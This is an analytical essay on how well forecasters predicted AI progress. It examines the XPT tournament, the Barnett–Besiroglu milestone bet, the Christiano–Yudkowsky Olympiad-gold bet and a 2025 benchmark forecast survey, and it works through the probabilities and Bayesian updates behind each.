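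The rule of always predicting no change can outscore accurate forecasts of unlikely events. Suppose there are 20 independent events, each with a true probability of 3%. The chance that none happens is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. If none does, a rule that gives every event 0% gets a perfect Brier score and beats a forecaster who correctly said 3% each time. The rule does worse in the long run, and a single event would give it an infinite penalty on the log score, but a few years of questions about nuclear weapons and bioweapons may be too few to show this.

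FRI's explanation does not fit the AI questions, where the quantities changed quickly and an event that both groups considered unlikely happened. Forecasting no change from Minerva's 50.3% on MATH would have missed the record at the start of 2025, 94.8%, by more than 44 points. On MMLU, the error would have been about 24 points, measured from Chinchilla's 67.5% to the 91.8% listed for o1. Forecasting no change would also have meant wrongly predicting that no AI would win Olympiad gold.

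Extending the trend would have worked much better on the two benchmarks, at least after Minerva's results. A straight line through the MATH scores from March 2021 and June 2022 passes 100% around the end of 2023. A line through the MMLU scores from September 2020 and June 2022 reaches 100% around the end of 2024. Capped at 100%, these forecasts for the end of 2024 would have been too high by about 5 points on MATH and 8 points on MMLU. They would have been less accurate over shorter periods, since the MATH line was about 15 points too high for June 2023.

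This success depended heavily on the starting date. On 29 June 2022, the day before Google published Minerva, a straight line through the MATH scores would have predicted almost no progress, with a score of about 7% at the end of 2024. On 1 July, the same rule would have predicted 100%. It was no help with the Olympiad, where there was no series of earlier AI medals to extend.

Participants also seem to have expected a slowdown in the resources behind AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch estimated that spending on the largest training runs would grow 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' range was 6% to 11%, and the experts' was 6% to 20%, including experts from outside AI. Over eight years, spending would grow about 2.3-fold at the top of the superforecasters'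 range and more than tenfold at the bottom of Epoch's. Both groups also expected algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch did, although the top of the experts' range slightly overlapped the bottom of Epoch's. Expecting slow growth in spending and slow improvement in algorithms would naturally lead to modest forecasts of benchmark scores.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

FRI compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

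Superforecasters were less worried about AI risk than experts, and they have better forecasting records. But the participants who made the most accurate short-run forecasts were not noticeably less worried than the rest. This weakens the argument for trusting the superforecasters' low risk estimates because of their records. It also weakens the opposite argument, that people who take AI risk seriously have shown themselves to be better forecasters in general.

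A weak or moderate link could still exist. With 169 participants, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Scores on a few dozen questions partly reflect luck, so their correlation with forecasting skill might be only 0.4. If the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk is 0.3, the expected correlation between scores and beliefs is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, too small to detect reliably. The 0.4 is invented for illustration, but any luck in the scores will make a real link look weaker.

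There is even less evidence about whether skill at forecasting AI in particular is correlated with any view of AI risk. The accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. The four reported AI outcomes are also closely related, so they provide much less information than four unrelated outcomes would.

The two sides in the dispute about AI risk also made fairly similar near-term forecasts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports much more agreement about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, although AI experts tended to give somewhat earlier dates for new capabilities. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. When two people give a benchmark result nearly the same probability, the likelihood ratio is close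 to one, so the result provides little evidence about which of them is right about 2100.

Other XPT questions resolve in 2030, and some divide the groups more sharply. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If Bostrom does, the experts will gain about 3.2 bits on the superforecasters; if not, they will lose about 0.12 bits. This question is closer to the dispute about long-run risk than a MATH score is, but its answer won't settle that dispute, because someone can expect AGI by 2030 and still think humanity will survive it.

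## A 2022 bet on a list of milestones, conceded early

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who research AI progress, put seven outcomes into a single bet, whereas Hypermind and the XPT collected a separate forecast for each.

They were answering a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) estimated, based on one week's research papers, a greater than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from "extremely dangerous levels of capability". It called on the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds AI safety work, to raise the alarm. The author withdrew that call within days but stood by the probability.

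Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called the claim strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of these milestones would occur by 1 January 2026:

| Milestone | Threshold |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Over 80% in every one of the 57 subjects |
| Computing power | One model's training run uses over 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices (self-driving projects excluded) |
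| MATH | Over 90% without a calculator or code |
| APPS, a programming benchmark | Over 80% of the competition-level problems, with one attempt each and every test case passed |
| Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal, on problems that were clearly not in the training data |
| Dishwashing robot | Washes dishes, unloads an ordinary dishwasher and fills a cabinet in under 120% of the human time, with an error rate below 1% |
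| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, counting those that a human driver prevented |

They also offered the same bet for 1 January 2030, at 3:1 in their favour. Two people accepted bets. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. To expect a profit, Tomás B. had to believe the chance of two or more milestones being met in time was above 50%, and Helm-Burger had to believe it was above 75%.

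Commenters objected that someone could accept the 30% claim and still refuse the bet. Suppose a person thinks there is a 90% chance of two or more milestones being met by 2026 if dangerous AI is close, and a 10% chance if it is not. Their overall probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%, too low to bet at even odds. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so a believer should give them far more than 30%. But in this example the person would have to raise the 10% estimate to at least 33% for the bet to be attractive, and the post included no estimate of that probability.

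Someone who expects a catastrophe also has little use for money that arrives just before it. Even if Helm-Burger had been certain to win, setting aside $1,500 for almost eight years to gain $500 would have returned only about 3.8% a year. So the small number of takers is weak evidence of how many people believed in short timelines.

### Two or more from a list

If seven independent milestones each have probability p, the chance that at least two occur is

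1 − (1 − p)⁷ − 7p(1 − p)⁶.

The two subtracted terms are the chance that none occurs and the chance that exactly one does.

| Probability of each milestone | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 23% | 50% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 34% | 75% |

Someone who gave each milestone a 25% chance of happening could still expect to lose the even-odds bet, because the chance of two or more happening would be 56%.

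The milestones were not independent, since cheaper computing or a better training method would help with several of them. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI progress is fast and a 75% chance that it is slow, and that each milestone has a 50% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each milestone still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of reaching two or more is 35%, compared with 42% if the milestones were independent. Reaching four or five becomes more likely, and so does reaching none.

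When each milestone is very unlikely, bunching instead raises the chance of meeting two or more. If each has a 5% chance, the chance of meeting two or more is about 4% if they are independent. It is about 9% if the 5% comes from a one in ten chance of fast progress, with each milestone having a 41% chance in that case and a 1% chance otherwise.

A shared cause also makes the first success more informative. With seven independent milestones at 20%, the chance of winning rises from 42% to 74% once one is reached. In the 25% example, the first success raises the probability of fast progress from 25% to 63% and the chance of winning from 35% to 79%.

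### The concessions

Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH less than three months after the offer. Barnett then put his chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These were the break-even probabilities, so by his own estimate he could no longer expect to profit from either bet.

By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Readers had already begun to declare the bet over. One cited GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4%, but that was an average, and the bet required 80% in every subject. Another cited a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, but the bet required that much spending on a single training run. Barnett wrote that he did not look forward to years of such claims. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

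Before conceding, he had gone through the list and found that he had reasoned poorly about almost every item:

- **MMLU:** Guessing earns 25%, and the trend pointed to 90% within a few years, so he no longer thought 80% would show much competence. A commenter disagreed, because ordinary people average only about 35%.
- **Computing power:** The amount used in training had been doubling every six months. Another three and a half years of this would multiply it by 128, enough to turn an $8 million training run into a $1 billion one at constant prices.
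- **MATH:** He estimated that about 80% of the problems were routine.
- **APPS:** DeepMind's work on its AlphaCode system had shown that incorrect programs could pass the tests.
- **Olympiad:** Paul Christiano, whose criteria the bet borrowed, might have exaggerated how hard a gold medal was.
- **Driving:** Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, so the threshold was lower than he had imagined.

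The robot was the only milestone he still thought he had been right about.

The APPS mistake was relying on defective tests, while the computing and MMLU mistake was setting thresholds close to where existing trends led. In a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett admitted that he had failed to extrapolate and that his timelines had been "simply too long".

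### What had happened by the deadline

No milestone had clearly been met when either man conceded. The first to be met was MATH, in May 2024, when Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 listed a score of 91.1% for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics. A second model helped choose among 256 attempts at each problem. The bet allowed models to work together and ruled out only calculators and code, which Google had not used. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in September, although *HARP* (2024), which introduced a harder set of competition problems, notes that the o1 results come from a 500-problem subset.

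The second was Olympiad gold in July 2025, which Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced for Google DeepMind in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) gives the score as 35 out of 42, certified by the competition's coordinators. In February 2025, when one more milestone was needed, Barnett and Besiroglu's chance of winning on Manifold had been 8%.

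The original post described MMLU and APPS as the most likely milestones. But the MMLU threshold may have been out of reach under the bet's rules. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024) checked 100 questions from each subject and found errors in 57% of those on virology. The official answer was wrong for about 30% of the virology questions, so a model that answered all of them correctly would score only about 70%. The best models of 2024 scored about 60% on the subject, and above 90% once the researchers removed the faulty questions. A model could reach 80% by memorising the wrong answers, but the bet excluded results from systems that had trained on the test.

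The APPS milestone is harder to settle because the bet required a published score on that benchmark, and by 2025 developers were reporting results on newer programming tests. The computing milestone required an estimate of a single training run's cost at cloud prices, which nobody had to produce once both men had conceded. The robot and driving milestones had not been reached.

Counting only the clear results, the takers won by the smallest possible margin, less than six months before the deadline. If the first Olympiad gold had come a year later, the 2026 bet would have depended on APPS scores and cost estimates.

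### Whether MATH was easy

Barnett said he mostly learned from Minerva's result that MATH was an easy dataset. It moved his median date for AGI forward by only a few years. He had previously relied on descriptions of the dataset. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), for example, said that straightforward school methods would not solve most of the problems. After Minerva he downloaded the dataset, read the problems himself and found many that needed only routine calculation.

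The human scores don't settle who was right. Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 problems each and an hour to solve them by hand. The four without a strong competition record scored between 40% and 75%, which seems low if 80% of the problems are routine. But people make mistakes on routine problems, and a score on 20 problems is uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

Barnett also argued that the earlier record of 6.9% was low because nobody had fine-tuned (trained further on the task) anything larger than GPT-2. In fact, Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 almost nine times the size of the largest GPT-2, and it scored only 5.6%. However, they had not given it the additional mathematical training that GPT-2 received, and OpenAI did not let them fine-tune the largest GPT-3. Barnett was right that the early scores came from a limited attempt, which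 made them a poor basis for the team's extrapolation that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%.

Results from 2024 supported his view of the dataset. The general-purpose version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.5% on MATH, close to the bet's threshold, but only 9.6% on the competition problems in the hardest of *HARP*'s six levels.

But models soon did well on the harder tests too. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17.5% on the 2025 AIME, a demanding American school competition, while its successor 2.5 Pro, released about a year later, scored 88.0%. Some of the hardest problems in MATH came from older AIME papers. If models had done well on MATH only because it was easy, they should have taken longer to do well on these tests.

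A high score can be explained by an easy benchmark, fast progress, or both, among other things, and evidence for one of these weakens the score's support for the other. Suppose the two are independent and each has a 30% prior probability. Suppose also that the chance of Minerva's score is 2% if neither is true, 30% if only one is, and 60% if both are. The score then raises the probability of fast progress from 30% to 62%. Learning that the benchmark is easy lowers it to 46%, still well above the original 30%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Barnett could be right about the dataset and still have reason to shorten his timelines.

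Barnett's explanation could have been tested. A commenter offered, at the same odds, to replace MATH with something that better represented what he had thought it measured. Barnett declined, saying he knew of no other good datasets and did not want to spend time looking for one. Naming a harder test would have committed him to a prediction, whereas anyone can call a benchmark easy after a model has done well on it. To his credit, he criticised the Olympiad milestone more than two years before an AI reached it.

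### Whether losing supported short timelines

After Barnett conceded, a commenter argued that he should now accept the claim he had bet against, because the bet was supposed to show that the claim was false and had failed almost three years before the deadline. The claim's range of three to seven years from 2022 meant 2025 to 2029, while Barnett's median was still 2047.

Barnett answered that the two dates referred to different milestones. Over two years, his median for an AI that does very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for one that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. *Updating my AI timelines*, which he wrote in December 2022, defines the later milestone as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar significance. His reasons for the change included ChatGPT's ability to reason over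 several steps and the prospect of much larger training budgets. He had also cut the delay he expected from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10, which alone could account for 10 to 17 years of the 23-year shift in the later date.

He had already made this argument when he took the bets, writing that there was a "huge gap" between good benchmark results and a large economic effect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says that some other forecasters similarly have long timelines because they consider benchmarks a poor guide, not because they expect slow progress on them.

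But Barnett had also said he would be baffled if AGI could be imminent while AI still failed at driving, washing dishes and mathematics word problems. On that view the milestones are necessary for AGI but not sufficient, so reaching them is weaker evidence for short timelines than missing them would be against. Suppose two or more milestones by 2026 are 95% likely if the short-timelines claim is true and 50% likely if it is false. Seeing them gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which raises a 30% credence to 45%. Seeing one or none would have lowered it to 4%.

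The commenter was therefore right that losing should count for something, but the loss was far from enough to establish the claim. Barnett's other forecast supports the same conclusion. He had said in 2022 that he would probably lose the 2030 bet. An outcome that someone already considers more likely than not can at most double the odds of any hypothesis against its rivals taken together, provided the outcome was also at least 50% likely under those rivals.

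The early concession also added little evidence. It reflected a change in Barnett's expectations before any milestone had clearly occurred, and the second milestone came only about five months before the bet's deadline. The claim itself has until April 2029, and its author never defined "extremely dangerous".

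## The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on Mathematical Olympiad gold

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) described his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win Olympiad gold, and wrote down in advance how he would change his mind if one did. This was two months before Barnett, who borrowed Christiano's Olympiad criteria, made his offer. Barnett and his critics, by contrast, argued about what Barnett's loss meant after he had conceded.

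In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano expected a fairly gradual rise, and Yudkowsky expected much less warning. They struggled to find anything to bet on. Yudkowsky named three events he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years, and someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano did not expect many such programmers either, and thought the dangers of AI would arrive before the $10 trillion model. He was willing to bet on economic growth, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended first. A bet on an Olympiad medal was easier to settle because the contest had a date and a scoring system.

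### The two predictions

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) attempt six problems over two days, with three problems and 4.5 hours each day. They write full proofs, each worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, roughly the top 8% receive gold. Winning gold required five complete solutions in seven of the ten Olympiads before 2025, and four in the other three.

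Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in at least one Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before the contest and kept to the time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Later in 2022, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave almost the same figure as Christiano. Christiano had at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but within a week he looked up past problems and medal cutoffs and raised his estimate.

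The two statements had slightly different deadlines. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", because he disliked an existing AI challenge's requirement that developers publish their system before the contest. Christiano was forecasting a system built before the Olympiad. He later said in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would have given about 10% if developers had had until December to attempt the 2025 problems.

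In the same comment, he said the AI had to earn full marks on enough problems, submit one final proof for each, and finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. Its developers had to choose the software and settings before 15 July 2025, and could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

### Choosing the hardest problem

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years. To avoid later arguments about which problem was hardest, he defined it as problem 6, with two exceptions. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

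Combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arranging things, often require a new idea. Many geometry and algebra problems can be solved by long calculations that are exhausting for a person but easy for a computer. An AI could therefore win gold in a favourable year without being able to solve the hardest problem. One commenter, who had served on the jury of another mathematics contest, suggested that a specialised program might have scored 35 points at the 2015 Olympiad without coming close to solving problem 6.

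Christiano later estimated that solving the kinds of problem he expected an AI to solve would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years. If a system had that ability for all four Olympiads, its chance of at least one gold would be between 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% and 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%. His 8% forecast therefore depended on such a system being unlikely to exist in time.

The rule for designating the hardest problem also had a weakness, because some three-variable inequalities that are very hard for contestants are trivial for a computer. Christiano thought there might be a 10% chance that one would be the designated problem during the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Given a serious effort, that route alone would have a 5% chance, more than the 4% he had announced for all routes together. He left the forecast unchanged and said it would be fair to hold such an outcome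 against him.

### Updates written in advance

Christiano wrote that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Gold might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, from 30% to 50%. He thought it would suggest that the pace of AI depends on how much engineering effort people choose to put in, rather than on a slow, smooth increase in scale. It would also be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and a sign that Christiano's ranges were too narrow.

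These numbers imply how strong he considered the evidence. Moving from 25% to 40% means moving from odds of 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2. For a hard takeoff the ratio is about 2.3. He did not say what he would believe if no AI won gold, but that follows too. A person's present credence has to equal the average of their possible future credences, weighted by how likely each is. If x is his probability of transformative AI by 2040 after four years without gold, then

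0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x,

which gives x = 23.7%.

| Statement | Credence in 2022 | If an AI wins gold | If none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |

Christiano already expected no gold, so its absence would have moved him by less than two percentage points on either question.

Christiano also listed what he could not learn from a gold medal. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result would not bear much on their disagreements about the nature of intelligence. It could not discredit trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had worked on theorem proving, so a jump there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. Theorem proving also had little economic importance, so the result would not show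 whether investors will spend heavily on more valuable uses of AI long before AI becomes transformative.

If an AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but by less. He would not update at all on a silver or bronze medal, which he thought was perhaps 20% likely.

Christiano had said in advance that gold would matter and which kind of gold would matter less, so he had less room to explain away a loss. Barnett decided that MATH was an easy dataset only after Minerva had done well on it.

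The updates assumed that the news would arrive all at once. According to a commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Manifold traders put the chance of gold at about 40% shortly before it happened. Someone who started with Christiano's numbers and came to share that estimate should already have been at 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 23.7% = 30% on transformative AI by 2040. The medal would then have added only 10 of the 15 points. This calculation ignores the other reasons people had to change their minds between 2022 and 2025, such as the release of ChatGPT.

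### One bit of epistemic credit

The stake that Christiano named was "epistemic credit", meaning how much more weight people should give to the winner's opinions. Imagine an observer who trusts both men equally. After the outcome, the observer multiplies each man's weight by the probability he gave to what happened. In base 2, the winner's gain is

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky if an AI wins gold,

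log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano if none does.

So after a gold medal, Yudkowsky would have twice Christiano's weight. Otherwise, Christiano would have about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. A commenter translated this into play money. Each man starts with 1,000 units, and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. After a gold medal, Christiano has 667 and Yudkowsky has 1,333. Without one, Christiano has 1,037 and Yudkowsky has 963.

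The lopsided stakes were fair because the outcomes were not equally likely. Based on their own probabilities, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits and Christiano about 0.04 bits.

Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit for a win, and asked him to state a higher probability beforehand if so. At 32%, for example, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits from a gold medal but lost 0.44 bits without one. Yudkowsky did not revise his number, and Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

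One commenter objected that observers should change their views far less, giving the winner perhaps 1.05 times the loser's weight after a gold medal and 1.005 times otherwise, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved his claim about doubling the weight into a footnote. He wrote that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to know whose general picture of AI was right. He added that people also had other evidence about both men, which overlapped with the evidence from the bet.

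The commenter's figures follow if Yudkowsky's picture of AI, worked out carefully, would imply a 12.3% chance of gold and Christiano's 11.7%, and the rest of the gap between 16% and 8% came from haste. The likelihood ratio is then 1.05 in Yudkowsky's favor if an AI wins gold and 1.007 in Christiano's favor if none does. It would take about fourteen independent results, each favoring Yudkowsky by 1.05, to double the odds of his picture relative to Christiano's.

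A reader thought that most people working in deep learning would give more than 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy, since he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion. If many people with quite different views of AI also expected gold, a gold does little to support Yudkowsky's view in particular. Christiano also pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the subject on which they disagreed most, and a forecaster tested only where he looks most mistaken will seem worse than he is.

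### The Olympiads of 2024 to 2026

AI first came close to gold in 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one below the cutoff for gold. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and people had to translate the problems into Lean first.

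One more point would not have settled the bet, because the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. PC Gamer's *Google's AI solved four out of six problems* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped grade the answers, as saying that human contestants would also have scored higher with that much time.

AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five of the 609 contestants managed, but this was not the event to which Christiano had given 4%. Under his rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3. Substituting problem 3 for problem 6 worked as he had intended. Epoch AI describes AlphaProof's answer to problem 6 as a long, tedious analysis of cases, reached by repeatedly applying the given property. Human solvers instead build up a series of general facts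 about the function.

In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) reports that no AI had previously reached the gold-medal score. Both systems were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the time limit. Luong and Lockhart report that Google had trained its model further on theorem proving and given it general hints about Olympiad problems. Google's model could explore several approaches in parallel before answering. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs and had to agree on every score.

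Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had been Jacob Steinhardt's doctoral student. In 2021, Steinhardt asked him to forecast the best MATH score in July 2025. Wei predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

The Manifold price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market resolved to yes once Christiano confirmed the result. Shortly before the contest, he had written that public progress in AI mathematics since the bet was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also thought he had overestimated how hard the problems were for a machine, as people often do in their own field, but he did not consider this the main reason for his low probability.

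Christiano was right about the hardest problem. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so problem 6 counted as the hardest, and neither company's system solved it. AI reached gold in one year out of four without solving the hardest problem, which was the outcome for which he had promised a smaller update.

A year later, AI models also solved the hardest problem. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. An investor who gave the same problems to four other leading models reported that each scored the full 42 points. Problem 6, listed in Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026), concerned common factors in a sequence of whole numbers, which is number theory, so it would have counted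 under Christiano's rule.

### Why the gold said little about ability

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 gold medals revealed little about progress because the mix of problems was unlucky. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) rates a typical medium problem at 25 and treats 50 as the effective maximum.

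| Problem in 2025 | Field | Rating | Result for the Google and OpenAI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved in the way people solve it |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved in the way people solve it |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved in the way people solve it |
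| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 Olympiad had only one hard problem, and it was exceptionally hard. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems with a difficulty rating of 25 or below, and only two other problems in that period were rated 50.

AI systems had already solved problems harder than the five that won gold. In May, Google announced that an earlier version of its system had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad. In 2024, AlphaProof solved that year's problem 6, which was rated 40. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, already publicly available, solved the 2025 problem rated 25 in one test that gave it several attempts.

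The proofs did not suggest a new kind of ability either. Problem 3 asks about functions that satisfy a divisibility condition, and the obvious step of substituting prime numbers soon leads to progress. On problem 1, the easiest for people, the models needed paragraphs of algebra to establish something that Chen's solution covers in a sentence. Epoch AI suspects that the models lacked the spatial intuition to see it directly. They did not find the right answer to problem 6.

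Suppose one system can solve every problem rated up to 25 and another every problem rated up to 45. Both would score 35 points on the 2025 problems and win gold, so the medal is no evidence for one over the other. If the Olympiad had included problems rated 35 and 40, only the stronger system would have solved them. The medal is evidence against a system that can solve only problems rated up to 20, which would have scored 28 and missed gold. But people who had followed the earlier results already had good reason to think the best systems were past that level.

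The medal also depends on how well the human contestants do. A system that could solve all the easy and medium problems but no hard ones would usually score 28. By Epoch AI's count, that score would have earned gold in about three of the previous ten years. An AI could therefore win gold one year and miss it the next with no change in ability.

Christiano and Yudkowsky made their bet in February 2022, and it needed only a clear outcome. Compared with what people knew then, a machine that could write five correct Olympiad proofs was important news. Epoch AI compared the same result with what people knew in June 2025, when earlier results had already shown most of the progress. It granted that the new result should change the mind of anyone who had not followed the earlier ones.

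Some of the progress did come in July. The systems could submit only one answer to each problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. Epoch AI considers this a real advance in reliability, because no program can check a proof written in prose. One commenter replied that such a proof can in principle be translated into a formal language and checked, so the result is weak evidence about performance on tasks with no such standard of correctness. Another thought the medal was obviously coming, but the 40% market price suggests that many people were much less sure, at least about the timing.

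Greg Burnham, who wrote both of Epoch AI's articles, made a forecast that missed because of the same unusual mix of problems. Before the contest, he gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6, or find a qualitatively creative solution. Both companies' models then solved problem 3. Burnham had named those two problems because they are normally the hardest, but a commenter calculated from past ratings that a problem 3 this easy had only about an 8% chance of appearing. If the forecast had instead named any problem that Chen rated 35 or higher, the event would not have happened.

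## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, people who followed AI were arguing about whether progress from scaling had stalled. AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with a survey asking people to forecast the state of AI on 31 December 2025. Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark, and the rest concerned dangerous capabilities, revenue and public opinion. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after data filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

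### Who answered and when

The organisers advertised the survey on Twitter, through their mailing list and among people they knew, so it mostly reached people already interested in AI. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in the field, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

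About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, with much higher scores on some of the survey's benchmarks. People who answered after that therefore had an advantage. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of the 413 people on the final leaderboard and 8th among the 138 who had answered before the announcement. So only 8 of the top 41 had answered before it, when about 14 would be expected if timing made no difference.

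### The benchmark results

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing 500 real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer, such as updating a spreadsheet | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
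| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems with answers a program can check | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means the model did no better than the starting code and 1 means it matched an expert's solution, so a model that beats the expert's solution scores above 1.

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath happened to fall very close to the result, although it pooled two groups that missed in opposite directions. The first group answered before OpenAI reported a score of 24% for o3, which was already above that group's median forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before that announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

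The later respondents had some reason to be misled, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own tests and the final result came from Epoch AI's, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%. Epoch AI's analyst made a similar mistake in May 2025, expecting a score clearly above 50% and considering even 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most graduate-level work seemed likely to approach 75%. But these levels did not match how difficult the problems were for models, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument without solving the problem properly.

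### Why two forecasts missed in opposite directions

Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench. A few dozen explained their forecasts, and their expectations about AI companies seem to have contributed to both errors.

Respondents expected companies to work hard on SWE-bench Verified because Anthropic often put it first when announcing a model. They also thought programming suited the new reasoning models. Some relied on the S-curve, the common pattern in which benchmark scores rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off near the top. o3's reported score of 71.7% seemed to be on the steep part of the curve, so they forecast a score near 90%.

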